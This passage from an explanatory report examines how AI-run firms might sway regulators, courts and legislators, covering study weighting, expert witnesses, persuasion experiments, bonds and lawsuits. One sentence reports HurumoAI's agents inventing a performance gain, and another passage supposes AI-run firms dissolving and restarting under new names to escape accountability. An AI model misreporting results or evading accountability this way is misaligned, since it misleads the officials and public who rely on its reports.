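An agency deciding whether a product is dangerous usually makes a weight-of-evidence finding, in which it judges all the relevant studies together. Suppose ten good studies each find that heaters without the new switch start 30% more fires. Now add 30 small studies that find no difference, and give each a quarter of the weight of a good one. Together the small studies count as much as 7.5 good ones, so the weighted average falls from 30% to about 17%, and a switch that looked clearly worth $4 might now look doubtful.

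If small studies are honest, some will overestimate the danger and others will underestimate it, so their average will be about right. The average shifts when the sponsor publishes only the studies that found nothing, or when the design hides the danger, for example by recording many heaters under the wrong model.

Even honest small studies can mislead a reviewer who counts them instead of averaging their results. If 30 studies each have a one-in-five chance of detecting a real danger, about 24 will report no significant effect, and a company lawyer can truthfully write that most published studies found no significant effect. The agency would then have to explain in its final rule why most of the studies missed the danger.

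Weak studies can also make a product look more dangerous than it is. In November 2026 scientists at a US federal institute posted three preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) linking glyphosate to cancer. In a hostile blog post, *The NIH Glyphosate Report*, Cremieux argues that the apparent risk comes mainly from the poorer studies. According to the post, three studies of farmers that adjusted for other chemicals found a 4% higher risk, well within the range of chance, while two that did not adjust found a 90% higher risk. An agency can guard against bias in either direction by setting its quality standards before it sees the results, but somebody has to apply them to every new paper.

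### The expert in the witness chair

A scientist who signs a ghostwritten paper may never have to answer a question about it. Williams did not reply to van den Berg or to Retraction Watch. Expert witnesses are much less able to stay silent, because opposing lawyers can question them under oath, usually before trial as well as during it.

US federal judges also screen experts before a jury hears them. Under the Daubert standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, the judge considers, for example, whether others have tested and peer-reviewed the expert's method, how often it produces errors, and whether the field accepts it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the party that calls the expert to show that the testimony probably helps the jury, rests on enough facts, and applies reliable methods reliably. Peer review counts in an expert's favor, so a commissioned paper can be useful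 in court as well as at an agency. Michaels argues that companies have also used Daubert to exclude scientists who testify for injured people, by attacking their studies one at a time.

A lawsuit over a 2020 explosion at a Houston factory shows how using AI can hurt an expert witness. 3M, one of the defendants, had hired an engineer to testify as an expert. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes how the opposing lawyers found a trace of ChatGPT in files they received the day before his pretrial questioning. When questioned, he handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault." The opposing lawyers told the jury that AI had written 90% of his report. The jury awarded $61.5 million and put 30% of the blame on 3M. Nobody can say how much the ChatGPT history affected the verdict, since the jury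 might have blamed 3M anyway.

An AI-run firm could hire an expert without any prior relationship, because many experts advertise and charge by the hour. But the expert must understand the analysis well enough to defend it, and AI does not shorten that work. In a case against Shell, a magistrate judge ordered Oreskes, the environmental group's expert, to disclose the AI prompts she had used to sort the company's documents, because the judge considered them part of her method. The order is on hold while a more senior judge considers it.

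Legislative committees also want a person to question. In October 2022 a committee of the British House of Lords heard from a robot artist called Ai-Da. The chair explained that the robot was not a witness in its own right and that its creator was responsible for what it said.

### Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by giving the jury an AI system's output directly or through someone who only ran the system. A federal advisory committee on evidence proposed a new Rule 707 that would hold such output to the same reliability tests as an expert's testimony.

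The committee received mixed public comments and did not advance the rule at its meeting in May 2026. Instead it prepared a new draft. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out this draft, which would ordinarily require a party to have an expert explain how the system produced its answer reliably. In exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as strong validation tests with a low error rate. In its notes, the committee is concerned that nobody can cross-examine an AI system, and it suggests that judges warn juries not to trust output just because a machine produced it.

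Proposed Rule 707 may never take effect. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that experts who met with the committee in October 2026 struggled to say where ordinary software ends and AI begins. By early November, officials were moving toward shelving the project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026). Without the rule, judges can still exclude unreliable evidence under existing rules, though courts may apply those rules differently. Some commenters on the proposal thought AI systems might one day prove their own reliability. If courts came to accept such proof, an AI-run firm could sometimes do without a human expert.

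Agencies can read a commissioned paper, or an AI system's analysis, without hearing from a witness. An AI-run firm would therefore find it easier to get weak research into a rulemaking than into a trial.

### Cheaper ways to check

The same tools can help people who suspect a company of selective reporting. The lawyers in the Houston case found the trace of ChatGPT by having Claude, Anthropic's AI model, scan 14,000 pages. A safety group could use software to compare every published trial of a product with the plan its researchers filed beforehand, and to flag planned outcomes missing from the published version.

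For drug trials, most of the material for that comparison is already public. Of the 409 highly cited trials from 2019 to 2022, 359 had made their full protocol available and 336 their statistical analysis plan, but only five had made their data available. So software could check whether researchers followed their plans in most of these trials, but could rerun the analysis in very few. The heater firm's 200 analyses would be easier to expose, because anyone could rerun them on the same public records.

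Software is less likely to reveal who really wrote a paper. The Stanford researcher John Ioannidis told AFP that ghostwritten papers are very hard to find without going deep into litigation, according to TerraDaily. Google now watermarks text from its Gemini app, and Anthropic plans to do something similar for Claude. A watermark can suggest that AI wrote a passage, but it doesn't show who gave the instructions, and honest scientists use AI too. The instructions would be much better evidence. An AI-run firm that had software write a paper for a professor to sign might keep them all, but getting them would probably take a lawsuit.

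## Why officials believe some sources and not others

An official who can't tell who wrote a paper can still ask what its backers stand to gain from it and what they would lose if it proved wrong. Economists have studied both questions for decades, mostly with small mathematical models in which an informed party tries to influence a decision-maker.

### Messages that cost nothing

The best-known model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call the message cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to send and the receiver cannot check it.

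Suppose an agency has to set the deadline for the new heater switch. Manufacturers could need 0 to 24 months to supply it, and the agency considers every time in that range equally likely. The space-heater firm knows how long they need. The agency wants the deadline to match that time, while the firm wants three months more. Each dislikes a deadline that is earlier than it wants as much as one that is later by the same amount.

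The firm can't credibly report the exact number. If the agency took its reports at face value, the firm would add three months to each. An agency that knew this would subtract three months, and the firm would then add six. But the firm can credibly make a rough statement, such as "less than six months" or "six months or more", and the agency will choose the middle of the range, which is 3 months or 15. If the truth is five months, the firm would like the agency to choose eight. Three is closer to eight than 15 is, so the firm has no reason to lie. Sobel and Crawford proved that in their model the sender always reveals only which of several ranges contains the truth.

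The ranges narrow as the two sides' interests get closer. If the firm wanted only one extra month, it could credibly use three ranges, divided at 4 and 12 months. If it wanted six or more extra months, the agency would do best to ignore it and pick 12 months. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, complete honesty is possible when interests coincide, and talk amounts to babbling when they are directly opposed. The real heater firm saves $12,000 for every month of delay, whatever the truth is, so the agency should give its unsupported word almost no weight. Better drafting would not help, because the agency's doubt comes from the firm's interest in delay.

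*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of work that the economists Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which senders can withhold information but can't lie. A skeptical receiver can then learn a lot by treating silence as bad news. If the agency sees results from four batches and knows that the switch manufacturer tested 20, it should assume that the other 16 weaken the manufacturer's case, but it can't make that inference without knowing the total.

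Most lobbying falls between these extremes, because a lobbyist can lie but may be punished for it. The punishment might be a fine, a lost lawsuit or a damaged reputation, and the harsher it is, the more reason an official has to believe the message.

### What a letter shows

Constituents' letters work differently, because legislators judge them partly by the effort people took to write them. The political scientist Michael Neblo told a House hearing that 22% of American adults in his survey said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year, though he thinks the true share is about one in seven (Neblo, 2025). Since most people never write, a letter has been a sign that its author cares.

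Suppose a state legislator receives 200 letters supporting a bill to set a later switch deadline. From experience, she thinks about 20 of every 100 such bills matter to many of her constituents. When a letter takes an hour to write, 200 letters arrive on 12 of those 20 bills (60%) and on 4 of the other 80 (5%). So when she sees 200 letters, the chance that many constituents care is 12 in 16, or 75%. The table repeats the calculation for letters that are easier to write, using invented but plausible figures.

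| Effort per letter | Chance of 200 letters if many care | Chance of 200 letters if few care | Her belief that many care, after 200 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| Five minutes | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Almost none | 95% | 80% | 23% |

In the last row, the letters move her belief only from 20% to 23%, because the ratio between the two chances has fallen from 12 to about 1.2. Silence becomes slightly more informative. If no flood of letters arrives, her belief drops to about 6%, compared with about 10% when letters took an hour, but she will rarely see silence when letters are this easy to write.

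People with a real grievance lose the most from this change. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) offers a rough parallel from hiring. It uses data from Freelancer.com to simulate a labor market in which written applications no longer reveal anything about the applicant. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Legislators, though, have more ways than an online employer to find out what people think.

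Legislators had begun to discount letters before chatbots arrived. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) argues that e-mail had already made one more message almost free, so trust in the source matters more than volume. In its survey of state legislators, the number of messages had no effect on how they responded to prominent issues and a negative effect on obscure ones. The table can't produce a negative effect, but one could occur if legislators assume that many letters about an obscure bill mean somebody paid for a campaign. However, the survey recorded only what legislators said they would do. Volume still seems to work on some people, since the officials in Southern California thought that 20,000 emails had swayed their air board.

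British offices are now adjusting to AI-written correspondence. Hollie Wickens, a caseworker for a Labour MP, estimates that half the emails her office receives involve AI, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026). The head of an association of council lawyers estimates that complaints to local councils have grown from about two pages to about 20. The effort of complaining used to filter out spurious complaints, according to TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'*. UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints* reports that another MP's office has stopped answering click-to-write campaigns so it can concentrate on individual letters. That rule favors individually worded letters, which AI can now produce as easily as form letters.

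### Emails to 7,200 legislators

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether legislative offices would notice the difference between letters written by students and letters written by AI. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote letters for and against conservative positions on six issues, including gun control and taxes. The researchers gave these letters to GPT-3, then one of the most advanced language models, and had it write new ones. A program then emailed 32,398 letters, a mix of the students' and GPT-3's, to roughly 7,200 state legislators.

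*Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that lawmakers' offices answered 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of GPT-3's, a small but statistically significant gap. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy. GPT-3's letters got slightly more replies on education, though chance could explain that, and fewer on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by up to four percentage points.

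Some offices did recognize AI-written letters. One GPT-3 letter came from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father. Legislators also noticed letters that never mentioned a local place, and some had districts so small that they could spot a false name. A modern model would rarely mismatch a name and gender, and Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports a warning that somebody with a voter database could remove the other clues.

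However, a reply doesn't show that the legislator believed the letter, because an office may answer out of courtesy and never pass the letter on. The students' letters did not come from constituents either, so the experiment compared two kinds of fake constituent letter. It did show that by 2020 a legislator could no longer tell from the text whether anyone had spent an hour on it, which is the assumption behind the bottom row of the table.

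Congressional staff now use AI to sort constituent mail (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so a model may read a letter before any person does. Kriner expects legislators to rely more on district polls and town meetings. An AI-run firm could pay for a poll, but it would have nobody to send to the meeting. Kreps is less worried. She thinks the move from paper letters to e-mail was a bigger change than the move from e-mail templates to GPT-3, and that legislators will adapt again.

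### Persuading strangers

Much larger experiments have since tested whether AI can persuade members of the public. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paired 6,923 people from an online survey panel with AI models or human persuaders. In the main studies, each pair discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, typically for 14 minutes, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after.

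The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a British fundraising company. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI model raised the average gift by about 21 pence over a comparison group, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

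The models seem to have won by supplying more information. They averaged 294 words a reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accuracy mattered less than quantity, and whether participants thought a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

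This is consistent with the theory, because Sobel and Crawford described how a careful listener should discount claims she can't check when she is thinking about the speaker's motives. The experiments measured what people do when they aren't thinking about those motives. Participants had little reason to ask what their partner stood to gain, since the partner was a stranger with no visible stake in the policy, and nobody told the participants whether it was a person or a machine.

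Officials usually know who is paying, so a regulator who reads a comment from a heater company expects it to favor heater companies. Officials also tend to know the subject. The models' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants with relatively high knowledge of the issue, compared with 7.0 among those with low knowledge. The more knowledgeable participants were still susceptible, but a trained regulator probably knows far more than a well-informed survey participant. Opponents can also answer a firm's claims in a rulemaking, whereas participants heard from only one persuader at a time.

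The effect also fades. Five to ten months later, the models' average effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Officials who take two years to write a rule have plenty of time to return to their earlier view, but a committee member who hears a pitch the night before a vote only has to stay persuaded until the vote.

Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their result may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. Lobbyists would agree, though they have an interest in saying so. In *AI in lobbying* (Cnockaert, 2026), Rob LeForte, who heads a Canadian lobbying firm, says that much of what he needs to know about officials never appears online and that he learns it over coffee and at receptions. Plural Policy, which sells software to lobbyists, tells its customers that a legislator takes their call because of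 a track record.

The experimental result probably applies best to a junior staffer who faces an unfamiliar subject and a deadline, and worst to an official who has dealt with the heater industry for ten years. Requiring firms to label text as AI-written may not protect the staffer. PsyPost describes an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues in which such labels did not stop political messages from persuading people. Disclosing who paid for the text, by contrast, tells the reader whose interests it serves, which is the information the receiver relies on in Sobel and Crawford's model.

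### Earning belief without people

A firm with no one officials know could try to earn their trust by building a record of accurate filings. A firm that lies may lose the value of that record. Suppose the heater firm saves $30,000 a year when officials believe it, through shorter disputes and fewer demands for proof, and expects to be in business for another ten years. Its record is then worth $300,000. A false claim that won a twelve-month delay would earn it $144,000. If the agency had a 50% chance of catching the lie, the firm would lose $150,000 on average, so honesty would be slightly more profitable. If the chance were only 25%, the average loss would be $75,000 and lying would be more profitable.

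A record of accurate filings takes years to build, and it exists only if somebody checks the filings. It is also weaker evidence of honesty when the firm expects to close soon. An AI-run firm might have less to lose than most, because its owner could dissolve it and have the same agents start another under a new name. A lobbyist can't start over so easily, and one who misleads a committee for one client risks the trust that serves the others. If the firm replaces its underlying model, ten years of accurate filings by the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

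Publishing data costs much less. The firm's agents could release every return, complaint and test log, with customers' names removed, and safety groups could rerun the analysis with their own software. The firm would lose some secrets to competitors. Officials would no longer have to trust the firm's calculations, but they would still have to trust its measurements. HurumoAI's agents, for example, invented a performance gain, and publishing it would not have made it true. The data is more credible when someone outside the firm produced part of it, such as a laboratory or customers who complained directly to a government database.

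An outside laboratory could check the firm's measurements by buying heaters from a shop, testing the switches and comparing the results with the firm's logs. This would take money but no personal ties between officials and the firm, though officials would be relying on the laboratory and the people who run it. An auditor that the firm selects also has reason to please it, much as company-funded drug trials tend to favor the sponsor. The agency could reduce that incentive by choosing the laboratory itself and billing the firm.

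The firm could also post a bond that it would forfeit if a claim proved false. If the agency catches half of all lies, the bond would have to exceed $288,000 to deter the $144,000 lie. An honest firm would get the bond back unless the agency wrongly ruled against it. If the chance of that were 2%, the bond's expected cost to the honest firm would be about $5,800, plus the cost of tying up the money. Because the bond would cost a lying firm much more on average than an honest one, officials would have more reason to believe a firm that posts it.

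Spending money in public is less useful. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, builds on work by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks, who showed that a sender can sometimes communicate more by visibly wasting money. A firm that spends $50,000 arguing for a delay shows that it expects to gain at least that much. In the heater case, though, a firm gains as much from a delay it does not need as from one it does, so the spending would not help the agency tell whether the firm needs the delay.

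Bonds suit claims that can soon be checked. If the firm says that nobody can deliver enough switches within six months, the agency will know in six months whether that was true. A claim that the switch makes no difference to house fires might take a decade to resolve, and the two sides could still disagree about the data. A neutral party has to decide whether the firm was wrong, and an agency would probably need legal authority to keep the money. A small firm might have to ask an insurer to put up the bond, and the insurer would want to investigate first. With a bond, the agency trusts a judge and an insurer instead of a person at the firm.

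Penalties work only if they affect someone who has something to lose. Canada's lobbying commissioner, Nancy Bélanger, told Cnockaert's newspaper that lobbyists who use AI must still take reasonable steps not to mislead with the data they share. That duty falls on the lobbyist, who has a career to protect, unlike the software in an AI-run firm. A fine can take money from the firm, and so from its owner, but if the owner has invested little, a large fine may do little more than bankrupt the company.

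The quickest way for a new firm to be believed is to use someone else's reputation, by joining a trade association, hiring a lobbyist or paying a scientist to sign a report. This is also the method that depends most on people, because they would be risking their reputations on claims that software wrote. A careful lobbyist would want to check the supplier quotes and the return figures before calling a committee's staff, and that would use up some of the same few hours that already limited how many campaigns the heater firm could run.

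## Lawsuits against regulators

An official can ignore a firm she doesn't trust, but her agency has to respond when the firm sues. The judge looks at the law and the agency's written record, and doesn't need to know anyone at the firm. Suing therefore depends less on personal relationships than most other channels do, though it requires a plaintiff whom the rule harms and, for a company, a licensed lawyer.

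### How a losing suit can change a rule

A firm can gain from a lawsuit it loses. A judge can grant a stay, which suspends a rule while the case goes on, though filing a suit does not suspend the rule by itself. The judge considers how likely the challenger is to win and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A one-year stay of the switch rule would save the heater firm $144,000, which it would keep even if the agency later won.

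Defending a rule also takes up staff time that might otherwise go to writing the next one. Agency staff have to assemble the record and help government lawyers explain it. If the court finds the explanation inadequate, it can send the rule back, and the staff must redo part of the work. An agency that expects this may settle by offering a later deadline.

Lawsuits can also make agencies more cautious about rules that nobody has challenged yet. An agency that lost a case over a cost estimate may write a longer justification next time, or choose a weaker limit that is easier to defend. A longer justification isn't always safer. *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* describes the conventional view that good economic analysis helps a rule survive in court, but warns that drawing attention to the analysis may add to the risk. Court rulings have also led agencies to nearly finish a rule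 before proposing it, because a large change afterward can mean starting again. This benefits firms that can reach officials before the proposal.

A challenger can often choose its court too. Federal law generally lets a company sue an agency in the district where it has its principal place of business, and when several plaintiffs sue together, one local plaintiff is usually enough. A trade association that likes the judges in a particular district can look for a member there to join the suit. Courts usually treat the place where executives direct a company as its principal place of business, so a judge might struggle to decide where an AI-run firm is based.

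The clearest evidence on AI and the choice of court concerns individuals. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) describes a rise in lawsuits in Vermont's federal court, which is small and handles cases quickly. From 2023, online groups of immigration applicants shared instructions for asking that court to make US Citizenship and Immigration Services decide their delayed applications. One guide recommended drafting the papers with Microsoft Copilot and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check them. Suits filed there by people without lawyers rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal year 2024. Each applicant had a real grievance, but if the agency decides their applications first, they move ahead of people who don't sue.

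### The dispute over delay

Some legal scholars think that procedural requirements, and above all the fear of being sued, have made rulemaking so slow that agencies avoid it, a problem they call ossification. The data mostly don't support the strong version of this claim.

Wagner found that courts had reviewed only 8% of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants. Public interest groups won nearly all of their suits, but to little practical effect. Suits against the EPA's most expensive rules are much more common. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Yackee and Yackee measured the volume and speed of federal regulation from 1950 to 1990. In *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2012), they examined rules from all federal agencies since 1983 and found no sign that procedure systematically hampered them. Bill Jordan studied 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back and concluded that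 judicial review "did not significantly impede agencies in the pursuit of their policy goals" (cited in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness*, 2012).

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* replies that many people with expert knowledge of particular agencies consider ossification a serious problem. Experts may remember the worst cases best, so their testimony is weak evidence about the average rule. But the studies' data cover only rules that agencies wrote. If an agency dropped a safety standard at the planning stage for fear of a lawsuit, or loosened a limit because its lawyers advised it to, a count of published rules would not show it. The studies are good evidence against general paralysis but provide little evidence about caution, and a firm that wants to weaken one rule doesn't need general paralysis.

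### Loper Bright

For 40 years, under the doctrine from *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), federal courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute as long as it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now have to find the single best reading themselves. Suppose Congress requires the new switch on "portable" heaters, and the agency decides that this includes a 60-pound heater on wheels. Under *Chevron*, the heater firm would have had to show that the agency's reading was unreasonable, but now it only has to persuade the judge that another reading is better.

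*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) counted 91 decisions from the first 14 months after the ruling. Courts accepted the agency's reading in 52 of them, or 57%. By comparison, *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, found that appeals courts upheld 71% of 1,558 agency interpretations from 2003 to 2013.

The results depended heavily on how the court described the statute. Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which the court found that Congress meant to leave them some discretion, but only 4 of the 19 in which it found the statute clear. Goodwin and Holm, whose think tank favors regulation, advise opponents of a rule to argue in their comments and briefs that its key terms are clear. Software could add that argument to every comment a firm files. But the argument may be weaker than it looks from these results, because a judge who already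 disagrees with the agency has reason to call the statute clear.

The fall from 71% to 57% is also hard to interpret. Some of the 91 cases concerned immigration or crime rather than business, and an agency could win on the statute and still lose its rule for another reason. *Deference Realities*, a study of about 500,000 court decisions, warns that win rates are an unreliable guide to the effect of legal doctrine. For example, challengers choose their cases and may bring weaker ones when they expect friendlier judges. A Justice Department tax lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* said agency win rates had been fairly consistent. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which supports the ruling, accepts in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) that the rate fell, and argues that Chevron had encouraged agencies to exceed their powers.

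### Corner Post

Days after Loper Bright, the Supreme Court decided *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*. Most courts had held that the usual six-year limit on suing over a rule began when the agency issued the rule, but the Supreme Court held that it begins when the rule first injures the plaintiff. Corner Post, a convenience store that opened in 2018, could therefore challenge a 2011 rule on the fees merchants pay when customers use debit cards. *Time Bars for Administrative Procedure Claims After Corner Post* points out that such newcomers can use recent precedents, including Loper Bright, to challenge old rules.

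In August 2025 a district judge cited Loper Bright in striking down the debit card rule but left it in force during the appeal, according to Cooley's *District Court Vacates Regulation II’s Debit Card Interchange Fee Standard* (2025). A federal judge in Kentucky has since upheld the rule, as ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports. An appeals court heard the Federal Reserve's case in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Debit Card Swipe Fee Appeal Hinges on Permitted Bank Costs* (2026).

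Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in her dissent of a "tsunami of lawsuits" and predicted that people would create new groups just to get around the time limit. AI-run firms would make that easier. Agents could register a company and start selling heaters through it within weeks, and old heater rules would then injure the company for the first time. If a court struck down a rule completely, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh thinks courts may, every other heater seller would benefit too.

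Arnold & Porter's *One Year After Corner Post, Has the Litigation Tsunami Arrived?* (2025) found very few suits by newcomers against old rules and no sign of companies created to bring them. In one suit, two companies founded in 2019 and 2023 joined several states in challenging a 1956 rule on licensing nuclear reactors. Kranz (2026), in *Federal Court Applies SCOTUS Holding in Corner Post*, describes another, in which a court struck down a 1992 Forest Service rule that let some logging projects skip detailed environmental review. The court considered the three plaintiffs separately and held that Oregon Wild had sued too late, because the rule first injured it in 2006, but that a group founded in 2020 had sued in time. The plaintiffs were environmental groups, so Corner Post can be used by groups outside industry too.

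The ruling is also narrower than the warnings implied. Corner Post's own lawyer writes in the Federalist Society's *Corner Post and Loper Bright* that almost all businesses are still too late to challenge the rules that harm them. The Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and several other statutes set their own deadlines, which the ruling did not change. The main federal law on consumer products gives challengers 60 days after a safety rule is issued, so a newly created heater company could not use the ruling to challenge a switch rule issued under that law.

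### What AI can do in a challenge

Software is better suited to challenging a rule than to most other lawsuits, because courts usually decide these challenges from documents, without witnesses or a jury. Shah and Levy explain that the plaintiff's task is to find a legal error in an existing record.

Reading that record is the easiest part to automate. Agents can go through every comment and flag objections that the agency never answers in the final rule. Software built by Spangher and colleagues did something similar by matching comments with the wording of rules. A lawyer can check a flagged passage in minutes, so false alarms waste little time. Agents can also redo the agency's arithmetic. They are probably less reliable at judging which errors a court will consider serious, which depends on the judge as well as the rule.

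Legal research is riskier. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found specialized legal research tools gave invented or false answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools are now old, and newer ones may do better.

More recently, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analyzed 12,842 complaints (the documents that begin a lawsuit) from people who sued without a lawyer, and flagged those whose style suggested AI drafting. The flagged complaints cited much more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and they were no more likely to win. This doesn't prove that AI made the cases worse, since people may have turned to AI for claims that no lawyer would take, but it does suggest that citing more law won't make a weak claim succeed.

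Software can choose a plaintiff by searching company records for firms that a rule recently began to affect, and it can choose a court by comparing judges' past decisions. Someone still has to ask the plaintiff to join, and a real business may not want its name on the suit.

### Invented cases

Lawyers who rely on AI without checking it have given judges many fictitious precedents. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, lists court decisions about this in his public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the database held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By October 10, 2026, the total had tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill. The database counts only the cases that somebody caught,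 and part of the increase may be because judges now know to look for them.

The penalties for false citations vary widely. Keckley's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers in November 2026 over a brief with false citations. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which a defense lawyer cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. By his own account, he found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but never checked the citations himself. When the judge demanded an explanation, he filed a reply that contained another false citation. The judge ended the case against his client by default and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59.

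An AI-run firm could catch citations to nonexistent cases by having a program look up every citation in a legal database. It is harder to check whether a real case supports the sentence that cites it. The New York lawyer's carelessness lost the client's case, so a firm that depends on AI drafting has a strong reason to pay someone to read the cases.

### What happens when briefs get cheaper

Suppose 50 rules cost the heater firm money. Over five years, one costs it $900,000, the switch rule costs $720,000, eight cost $150,000 each and 40 cost $30,000 each. Challenging a rule takes a lawyer 300 hours of reading, research and drafting, plus 40 hours of checking, signing and arguing. At $500 an hour, a suit costs $170,000. If the firm has a 20% chance of winning, a suit is worth filing only when the rule costs more than $850,000, so the firm challenges only the $900,000 rule.

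If AI does the 300 hours for almost nothing, the challenge costs $20,000, and any rule that costs the firm more than $100,000 is worth challenging. The table also includes a hypothetical case in which courts let software file on the firm's behalf, so the firm pays only the $405 federal filing fee and about $600 for computing.

| Who does the work | Cost of one challenge | Smallest stake worth suing over | Rules worth challenging, of 50 |
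|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer does everything | $170,000 | $850,000 | 1 |
| AI drafts, lawyer checks and argues | $20,000 | $100,000 | 10 |
| AI alone (not allowed for a company) | about $1,000 | $5,000 | 50 |

The middle row depends heavily on the odds of winning. If the firm were half as likely to beat each of the eight $150,000 rules, a suit against one of them would bring in $15,000 on average and cost $20,000, so the firm would file two suits instead of ten. The last row depends on the odds less. According to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of their federal cases from 1998 to 2017. Even with a 4% chance of winning, a suit against one of the $30,000 rules would bring in $1,200 on average and cost about $1,000, so the firm would still challenge all 50.

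Cheap briefs also make it worthwhile to sue just to delay a rule. If the firm has a one-in-five chance of a one-year stay of the switch rule, the stay is worth $28,800 on average. The challenge costs $20,000, so it is worth filing even if the firm is certain to lose the case itself. At $170,000, the same suit would cost more than it is worth. Judges are less willing to grant stays in weak cases, but the firm would break even with a 14% chance of a stay.

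Individuals can sue without a lawyer, and they are already filing more suits this way. People without lawyers filed an average of about 23,000 federal civil suits a year from 2005 to 2022, 41,490 in 2025, and 29,323 in 2026 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). Shah and Levy found that their share of cases stayed near 11% for two decades, then reached 16.8% in 2025. The growth was in simpler disputes, such as civil rights and consumer credit, with hardly any in fields like patents. In a sample of 1,600 complaints, the share containing AI-written text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Because everyone got AI tools at about the same time, Shah and Levy can't prove that AI caused the increase, but they think it is hard to explain otherwise.

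### Rules that AI helped write

As agencies turn to AI for rulemaking, they are giving challengers something new to attack in court. In 2025 DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). As described earlier, the Department of Transportation plans to draft rules with Gemini. In August 2026 former federal officials warned that courts might overturn actions associated with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

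That warning was mostly about software that sorts public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each comment supports or opposes a proposed rule. The law requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions, and Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI center at the University of Florida, says people generally can't understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. A challenger could argue that an agency that relied on the software's conclusions can't adequately explain its decision. That argument would be weaker if staff had read the important comments and written the answers themselves.

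Challengers first have to find out how the agency used AI. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher lists questions that his group put to one agency in a comment, including which product it used, what prompts staff entered and how they checked the output. He doubts that every use of AI triggers a duty to disclose, but thinks an agency must at least give a reasoned answer to a comment that makes the legal case for disclosure. An AI-run firm could attach these questions to every comment it files. If the agency ignored them, the firm would have another argument in court, and if the agency answered, the firm's agents would know where to look for mistakes.

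Rules that industry likes have the same weakness. Agencies generally have to use notice and comment to repeal a rule too, so a safety group could challenge a hasty AI-written repeal of the heater rule. If the group won, a firm that had stopped buying switches might have to start buying them again.

### Standing, judges and lawyers

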